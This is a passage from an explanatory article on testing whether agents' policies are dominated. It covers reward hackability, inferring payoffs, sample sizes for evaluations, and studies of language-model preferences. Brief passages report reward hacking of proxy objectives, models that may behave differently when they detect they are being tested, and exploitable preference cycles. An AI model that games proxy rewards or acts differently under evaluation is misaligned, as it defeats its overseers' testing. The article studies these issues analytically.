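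Minimax regret is NP-hard to compute, a result attributed to Xu and Mannor, so probably no algorithm is fast for all cases. The dominance test is easier because, for a fixed policy, the shortfall is a convex function of the reward function, shaped like a bowl. The test only requires finding the bottom of the bowl, which is easy. Computing maximum regret requires finding the highest point on the rim, and there may be a great many places to check. For example, the fast policy A passes the dominance test because its smallest shortfall is 0, but its largest is 6.

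### Testing a shortlist

The owners may want to discard most options now and choose among the rest once they know the payoffs. Yang (2026), in *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning*, studies an agent that must reserve some first actions before it learns how to weight several criteria. Once it knows the weights, it can plan the remaining steps freely.

In Yang's example, a dispatcher can reserve any of four loading bays. Each bay allows certain pairs of totals on two criteria, and each criterion's weight can be anything from −1 to 1.

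| Bay | Totals it can reach |
|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0), (2, 0), (1, 2) |
| 2 | (0, 2), (2, 2) |
| 3 | (0, 0), (0, 2) |
| 4 | (2, 0), (2, 2) |

All the totals lie in a square. Each corner is the only best total for some weights, but (1, 2) never is. A shortlist therefore loses nothing exactly when it can reach all four corners. Bays 1 and 2 can do this together, and so can bays 3 and 4. If the dispatcher reserved only bay 1, the loss could be as high as 1. This happens, for example, when the weights are −1 and 1, for which the best total is (0, 2).

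Yang proves this corner rule in general. The rule resembles Cheng and Börgers's result on uniquely optimal policies, except that here each reserved action comes with a set of plans. One set of test weights, with at most one for each corner, is enough to check every possible shortlist. In some problems no smaller set is enough, so trying a few typical weights can miss a loss.

Checking a shortlist is much harder than checking one policy. Yang shows that it is coNP-complete when the possible plans are the paths through a network, even with only two first actions. Every bad shortlist has a short proof that it is bad, namely a path whose total it cannot match, but probably not every good shortlist has a short proof that it is good. Finding the smallest good shortlist is harder than checking one. If the number of criteria is fixed and each step adds at most one unit to one criterion, checking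 becomes tractable, but finding the smallest good shortlist remains NP-complete for two or more criteria.

### When two reward functions never disagree

Dominance would settle every comparison if all plausible reward functions ranked policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues ask whether two reward functions can differ without ranking any two policies in opposite orders. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if, for some policies π and π′, the first function gives π′ a strictly higher value and the second gives π a strictly higher value. They are motivated by the case of a designer who trains an agent on a proxy reward and wants no improvement on the proxy to lower the true reward.

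Unhackability is uninteresting if either reward function is trivial on the set of policies, meaning that it gives them all the same value, or if the two are equivalent, meaning that they put the policies in the same order, including ties. The theorem states that for any finite process, if a policy set contains an open set, then any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on the policy set are equivalent on it. A policy set contains an open set if, around some policy in it, every small enough change to the action probabilities stays in the set. The set of all stationary policies meets this condition. The looser version in the paper's abstract, that two reward functions can be unhackable over all randomised policies only if one of them is constant, leaves out equivalent pairs.

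The proof relies on linearity. An open set of policies has visit vectors that fill a small region in every direction the process allows. Through any point in that region, each non-trivial reward function has a flat surface on which its value doesn't change. If two functions have different surfaces, a short step from the point can raise one value and lower the other, so the functions rank the policies at the start and end of the step in opposite orders. If the surfaces coincide, the functions must increase in the same direction, or they would disagree everywhere. They then rank all policies in the same order.

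The same thing happens with the robot. The order of the four policies on the menu is D, A, B, C at both *c* = 1.5 and *c* = 1.9. But A earns more than a half-half mixture of B and D at *c* = 1.5 (5.5 against 4.875) and less at *c* = 1.9 (4.3 against 4.575).

Two reward functions can partly agree on a finite set of policies. At *c* = 4/3, A and D tie and the order is otherwise the same as at 1.5, so the two values of *c* are neither equivalent nor hackable on the original four policies. Skalse and colleagues state that every reward function has a non-trivial partner of this kind on any finite set of policies with at least two different visit vectors. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this by adding that the visit vectors must not all lie on one line. If they do, a reward function can only rank the policies in order along the line, in reverse order or all equal, so two non-trivial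 functions either agree completely or reverse every strict ranking.

For dominance, the theorem means that some comparisons will stay unsettled whenever the plausible set contains two non-trivial reward functions that are not equivalent. The best policy can still be settled, as it is here, since D is best at both *c* = 1.5 and *c* = 1.9. Skalse and colleagues show that considering only nearly optimal policies does not remove the disagreement, but the losses involved can become very small. Replacing D with A one time in ten loses 0.025 deliveries at *c* = 1.5 and 0.085 at *c* = 1.9, while replacing it with B one time in twenty loses 0.0875 and 0.0575. Switching to B is therefore the worse change at *c* = 1.5 and switching to A is worse at *c* = 1.9, but neither loses even a tenth of a delivery. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, and suggest counting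 only reversals where the loss exceeds some threshold. With a threshold of 0.1 deliveries, this reversal would not count, but the one between A and the half-half mixture of B and D still would, since choosing wrongly there loses 0.625 at *c* = 1.5 and 0.275 at *c* = 1.9.

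## Testing a learned agent whose payoffs are unclear

A learned agent's policy comes from training, and nobody writes down what payoffs it serves, if any. Suppose the robot's owners replace its fixed plans with a neural network trained on thousands of past shifts. Before asking whether the network's policy is dominated, they must decide whether to judge it by their own payoffs or the robot's. The policy is dominated under the owners' payoffs if a single rival policy does better at every *c* they consider plausible, and under the robot's payoffs if a single rival would give the robot more of whatever it pursues.

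A policy can be optimal under the network's own payoffs but dominated under the owners' payoffs. For example, the network may have learned to linger at the charging station. If its own payoffs favour a full battery, lingering may be the best it can do. The policy is still dominated for the owners if a robot that left on time would make more deliveries and break no more parcels.

### Every policy is optimal for some payoffs

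If the tester knows nothing about the agent's own payoffs, no policy can fail the test. A payoff function that gives every outcome the same number makes every policy optimal, and a policy that is optimal for some plausible function is never strictly dominated. No policy can fail a test for weak dominance either. If a rival does better than the policy under one payoff function, it does worse under the same function with its signs reversed, and a tester who rules nothing out must count both functions as plausible.

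Excluding constant reward functions changes little. In a Markov decision process, a policy is optimal if the reward is 1 for every action it might take in the current state and 0 for any other. By this standard, a robot that drives in circles all day is therefore making no mistake.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell met this problem in 2000, when they studied how to infer a reward function from an agent's behaviour. They described all the reward functions for which an observed policy is optimal in a known finite process, and pointed out that the constant ones are always among them. The robot that can work fast or carefully shows how little behaviour reveals. If it always works fast and makes no mistakes, an observer who knows each policy's discounted step counts learns only that

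1.6 · *r*(fast) + 0.4 · *r*(repair) ≥ 2 · *r*(careful).

This holds if a fast step earns 2, a careful step earns 1 and a repair step loses anything up to 3. It also holds if fast and careful steps earn the same and a repair step earns more. To choose among the candidate reward functions, Ng and Russell had to add criteria, such as favouring those under which the observed policy does much better than its alternatives.

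Inference is harder still if the agent may make mistakes. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that an observer must then separate what the agent wants from how well it pursues it, when both are unknown. A robot that always works fast may like fast work and plan well, or it may dislike fast work and plan so badly that it always picks what it likes least. Both explanations fit every observation, and Armstrong and Mindermann argued that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to identify the right one. A dominance test therefore risks being circular, because the tester needs the payoffs to recognise a dominated choice, but inferring payoffs from choices usually assumes that the choices are good.

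Later work on assistance games studies the reverse case, in which a robot learns a person's payoffs from her choices. The robot can act at once, do nothing, or defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the robot always stays under her supervision if she chooses rationally. When she sometimes errs, it stays under her supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about her payoffs. A tester who infers an agent's payoffs has a similar reason to keep a set of candidate payoffs instead of one best guess.

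### Restrictions give the test its content

Suppose the robot picks C from the menu A, B, C. For the owners this is a mistake, because a mixture of A and B beats C at every *c* from 1 to 4. But if the owners are asking about the robot's own payoffs, they can't assume that range applies. They might assume only that the robot's payoff is some weighted sum of deliveries and breakages. A robot whose payoff is twice the breakages minus the deliveries gets −4 from A, −4 from B and −2.8 from C, so C is its best choice. It would still choose C if D were available, since D gives it −5.

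The owners can call C a mistake only if they also assume that the robot does not dislike deliveries. That assumption is plausible for a robot trained to deliver parcels, but it depends on what training does, and the robot's choices from this menu can't confirm it.

Another useful restriction is that the agent has the same payoffs in every choice. Suppose an agent picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea. No single payoff function makes all three choices strictly best. But the cycle alone is not a dominated policy, because the agent gets one tea, one coffee and one juice, and it would get the same drinks by choosing the opposite way each time. It loses something only if it pays for each choice, as in a money pump. A cycle without prices might reflect indifference, or options that the agent can't compare.

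### What the designers must supply

The owners' payoffs are easier to restrict, because a tester can ask the owners. Testing the network against those payoffs requires a set of rival policies, a plausible set of payoff functions and the expected outcomes of each policy.

A natural menu for a learned agent contains every policy that the same network could follow with different weights. Nobody can list these, so a tester must use a shortlist, such as earlier versions of the network, the old hand-written plans and the current policy with small changes. Passing the test shows only that the network is undominated relative to that shortlist.

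The plausible set is difficult for a different reason. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study designers whose true payoffs are too complex to write down, and an agent that maximises a stand-in for them. They derive a lower bound on how much information about the true payoffs the stand-in must contain for the agent to be safe:

information ≥ (1/*p*) · *d*(*V*†, *V*₊).

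Here *V*† is the lowest average payoff that the designers count as safe. *V*₊ is roughly what they would get if the agent maximised a payoff function chosen without any knowledge of their wishes, with negative payoffs counted as 0. *d* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probabilities are. *p* is an upper limit on the probability that even a capable agent can bring about any one particular outcome. If *V*† is 0.5 and *V*₊ is 0.01, the bound is about 2,330 bits when *p* is one in a thousand and about 2.3 million bits when *p* is one in a million.

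The bound assumes that the payoffs of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one reveals nothing about another. Real payoffs are related. Someone who learns that breaking one parcel is bad can guess that breaking two is worse, so a short description may be more informative than the formula implies.

The same model shows a limit of dominance tests that does not depend on this assumption. An agent that fully maximises the wrong payoff function is not strictly dominated on any plausible set that contains that function, however badly it does by the designers' true payoffs. A harmless agent, meanwhile, may fail the test. Marklund and colleagues describe an untrained humanoid robot that falls over and lies on the floor, where it does little damage, but almost any useful policy dominates its policy. They conclude that under their conditions the danger comes from competence, and that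 limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount can both avoid catastrophe and produce something valuable.

### Dominance is easier to prove than to rule out

To prove that the network's policy is dominated, a tester needs only one other policy that does better at every plausible *c*. The tester can find that policy by any method, however many others exist. For example, if slowing down near the stairs prevents breakages without reducing deliveries, the original policy is dominated.

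To show that a policy is undominated, the tester must rule out dominance by every other policy. Where the theorems apply, an undominated policy is best for some plausible payoff function, so the tester must find such a function and show that no policy does better under it. The linear program for small problems did this using a complete model of the process. For a large network in an office building, the tester would have to know the best achievable payoff in that building. Even if further training finds nothing better, a better policy may exist that the training method missed.

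A tester can partly get round this in two ways. Sometimes the payoff has a known ceiling, such as delivering every parcel and breaking none, and no policy can beat one that reaches it. The tester may also know an upper limit on what any policy could earn at one plausible *c*. If the network falls short of that limit by 0.3 deliveries there, no rival can beat it by more than 0.3 at every plausible *c*. The second result is often more useful, because some small correction probably dominates almost every learned policy, and the owners mainly need to know how much they are losing.

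### How many episodes a comparison takes

Without a model of the building, the tester has to run the policies and average their payoffs. If every episode's payoff lies in a range of length 1, then by Hoeffding's inequality the chance that the average of *n* independent episodes differs from the true mean by ε or more is at most 2*e*^(−2*n*ε²).

Suppose the tester compares three policies under two payoff functions, one for each end of the range of *c*. This gives six averages. The chance that at least one of them is off by 0.05 or more is at most

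6 · 2*e*^(−2*n* · 0.05²) = 12*e*^(−0.005*n*).

For this to be at most 0.05, *n* must be at least ln(240)/0.005, or about 1,096.1. The tester therefore needs 1,097 episodes per policy, and can score each episode under both payoff functions. Bounding the error at the two end values of *c* is again enough, because the error at any other *c* is a weighted average of those two errors. Similarly, the error for a mixture of the three policies is a weighted average of their individual errors.

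| Policies compared | Largest error allowed | Episodes per policy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 1,097 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 4,385 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 27,404 |
| 300 | 0.05 | 2,018 |

Halving the error takes four times as many episodes. Comparing a hundred times as many policies takes fewer than twice as many episodes per policy, though the tester must still run every policy.

The difference between two averages can be off by twice as much as either average. With errors of up to 0.05 in each average, the tester can declare dominance only if the measured lead is above 0.1 at both ends, and can count on finding it only if the true lead is above 0.2. For the robot, suppose the payoff of a single shift can vary over a range worth 40 deliveries. D leads C by at least 2.1 deliveries on average, or about 0.05 of that range. The tester would need about 15,900 shifts per policy to be sure of detecting this lead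 in a three-policy test, or more than 14 years at three shifts a day. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst possible variation, so fewer shifts may be enough if results vary little or if the tester runs both policies on matching loads and compares them shift by shift.

### What the episodes leave out

Such a test can easily miss rare harms. If a policy starts a fire once in 10,000 shifts, there is a 90% chance that 1,097 shifts will include no fire. If none occurs, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that fires happen on fewer than about one shift in 366. Rescaling the payoffs doesn't solve this. If a fire is as bad as losing 10,000 deliveries, and the payoff range is wide enough to include it, an error of 0.05 equals at least 500 deliveries, which would hide any ordinary difference between policies. If the range excludes fires, the guarantee doesn't cover them.

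The calculation also assumes that test episodes are independent and come from the same conditions as later use. A test in a dry summer is weak evidence of how a robot will perform on wet floors in winter, and episodes are not independent if the robot learns from each shift. An agent may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that language models sometimes recognise tests and that this can change how they behave.

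Running more episodes will not reveal a better policy that was left out of the comparison. The 1,097 episodes could establish that the network is better than both alternatives at every plausible *c*, even if an untested route through the car park dominates all three.

### Consistent choices in language models

Recent experiments on the preferences of learned agents have mainly studied language models. Most of these experiments concern the models' own payoffs and use consistency across choices as the restriction.

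Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs from a list of 500 written outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The model had to answer "A" or "B". They repeated each question, swapped the order of the options and combined the answers. They then gave each outcome a mean value μ and a variance σ², and set the chance of choosing *x* over *y* at

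Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This is a real restriction. The list contains 124,750 pairs, and 1,000 numbers must account for the choices among them. The fit on pairs held back from the estimation improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, whereas fair coin tosses would produce cycles in 25%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average value of its outcomes.

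The results support the claim that one payoff function describes most of the answers, which is weaker than the claim that the agent avoids dominated choices. They do not test for dominated choices directly. Neither outcome in these pairs is better than the other under every plausible payoff function, so no answer is a clear mistake.

The most widely discussed finding was that OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared to value lives differently by nationality, trading about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Such exchange rates depend on the further restriction that the value of *N* lives has the form *a* ln(*N*) + *b*.

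In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether the forced choice had created this ranking. They had GPT-4o compare lives in 11 countries. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale that offered it. They averaged ratings instead of fitting exchange rates, so this is not an exact replication, but it is strong evidence that the ranking depended on the form of the question.

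Mazeika and colleagues had found that the values they estimated for GPT-4o and a smaller version stayed much the same across seven languages, different wordings and different labels for the options. But every form of the question still made the model pick one of two outcomes. They noticed that models sometimes choose "A" whichever outcome it stands for, and they treat this as a way of expressing indifference when the format gives no option for it. Averaging over both orders of the outcomes turns such answers into a 50–50 split, which improved the fit.

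A neutral answer could mean indifference or a preferential gap, and the difference matters for the coherence argument. A tester could distinguish them by adding one life to one side. This is sure to settle the choice if the model is indifferent, but might not if it has a preferential gap.

### When the model must do what it chooses

Merely stating a choice has no consequences for a model. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models from ten providers carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, each model saw 900 pairs of questions and had to answer the one it picked from each pair. In another, each model saw 720 pairs of professional tasks and had to start work on the one it picked from each pair. The researchers stopped that work after 300 tokens (short pieces of text), but the models were not told this before they chose.

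More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices among questions, with a correlation of −0.67. Part of this correlation came from weaker models that favoured the option in a particular position. Without the models that did this most strongly, the correlation was −0.60 over 14 models, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. For professional tasks, the correlation was much weaker, at −0.25 over 13 models.

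Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered figures because they consider a cycle incoherent whatever causes it. But the cause matters for dominance. If the model has no preference between two options, a habit of taking the first does not lower its payoff. The habit becomes a dominated policy if the model also takes the first option when the second is clearly better.

Another of their experiments shows how a model's own payoffs can differ from its designers'. Each model chose between a task of a given size and one twice as long. At similar output lengths, most models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words, than for creative ones, such as writing metaphors. The difference was larger in more capable models. If tedium lowers a model's payoff, choosing the shorter list is not a mistake. But for a user who wants as much sorted as possible and pays the same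 either way, always choosing the longer list dominates a policy that sometimes chooses the shorter one. The experiment did not specify such a user, so it does not show that the models were failing anyone.

The models may have known this was an experiment. Wang and colleagues think this matters less here than in most evaluations, because the choices had real consequences for the models and there was no obvious right answer to aim for.

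### Choices with a clearly better option

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, come closer to a direct test. They asked 12 models to choose between investments described by an expected return and a standard deviation, a measure of risk. In some pairs, one investment had a higher expected return and lower risk. All 12 models scored perfectly on these pairs.

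The score is less demanding than it sounds. A model passes if it gives the better investment a higher probability than the worse one, so choosing it 51% of the time is enough, even though a policy that picks the worse investment 49% of the time is dominated by one that never picks it. The score also combines the two orders in which the options can appear, so a model could favour the worse investment when it comes first and still pass if it favours the better one more strongly when the order is reversed.

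"Better" here also depends on a restricted plausible set. A gamble with a 10% chance of returning 40%, and otherwise nothing, has an expected return of 4% and a standard deviation of 12%. A certain return of 5% has a higher mean and a standard deviation of zero, but an investor who needs at least 10% should still take the gamble. Buchanan and Foster acknowledge that someone who seeks risk might choose the riskier investment. Their claim that the models respect stochastic dominance is too strong, because a higher mean and a lower standard deviation do not guarantee dominance.

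They also added a third investment that was worse than both of the others. This should not affect the odds of a model choosing one of the first two over the other, but it did in every model. On their scale, 1 means the odds stay the same and 0.5 means they change threefold. The models' average scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.92. Such a shift hardly matters to the investor if the first two investments are nearly equally good for them, but it allows someone who controls the menu to influence the choice without offering anything attractive.

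When both options were the same investment, several models almost always chose the same label. This is harmless because the investor gets the same thing either way. Cycles were rare. When the first two choices in a chain implied a third, the models made that third choice between 86% and 100% of the time, and Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate.

All 12 models answered with a single token and without reasoning first, so the results may not hold for models that reason before choosing. Buchanan and Foster also trained a small open model towards two chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices matched the targets closely. Testers could therefore check a method for inferring payoffs by training known payoffs into a model and seeing whether the method recovers them.

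### From choices to effort

If a model pursued its stated preferences as payoffs, it should work for the outcomes it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first fitted values to each model's choices among outcomes, such as policies or lives saved in different countries. These values predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won. That outcome was either high or low in the model's own ranking.

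A panel of other models compared the results without seeing the promise. Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of untied comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The models could have done better, since a direct instruction to make an effort improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations, and work done under that instruction won 76.8% of comparisons on average.

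The models' policy looks dominated because trying harder would have raised the chance of an outcome they claimed to prefer. That conclusion holds only if their stated values are their payoffs, effort doesn't lower those payoffs, and the models believed in the sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence of motives that carry over to other settings. The experiment doesn't show whether the models had such motives and pursued them badly or never had them.

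The form of the choice may matter. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their highest-valued option in more than 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, but these models only had to state a choice. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose actions with uncertain results, and found that preferences inferred from those actions described later actions substantially better than stated preferences did. A tester who wants a plausible set for a model's own payoffs should therefore start from choices like those the model will face in use.

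### Money pumps and other people's money

Buchanan and Foster warn that a trader could use a cycle in a model's answers to drain wealth from the person the model acts for. Their test of cycles doesn't demonstrate such a money pump, because it puts each question in a separate session. The model carries neither holdings nor memory from one question to the next, so it can't lose anything or protect itself by remembering what it has turned down.

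Inconsistent prices come closer to showing a loss. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) studies models that estimate how much a person would pay for things. If the estimates come from one payoff function, the difference between two items' prices should equal the payment that makes the person indifferent to swapping one for the other. The models' answers did not fit any single function.

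This could cost the person money. Suppose a model values a lamp at 20 and a mug at 12, but rates the mug plus 5 in cash as equal to the lamp. An agent that trades at these prices could buy the lamp for 20, exchange it for the mug and 5 in cash, and sell the mug for 12. It would end up with neither item and 3 less in cash, so declining all three trades would have been better.

A proper test would offer such trades one after another in a single session, let the model keep what it acquires, and compare the result with refusing every offer. Testers should vary whether the model is told which offers are coming, since only a foreseeable loss counts against it. If the model trades for a user who wants only the money, testers don't need a theory of the model's own payoffs. A sequence that leaves the user with the same goods and less money is worse than no trade under every payoff function the user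 could plausibly have.
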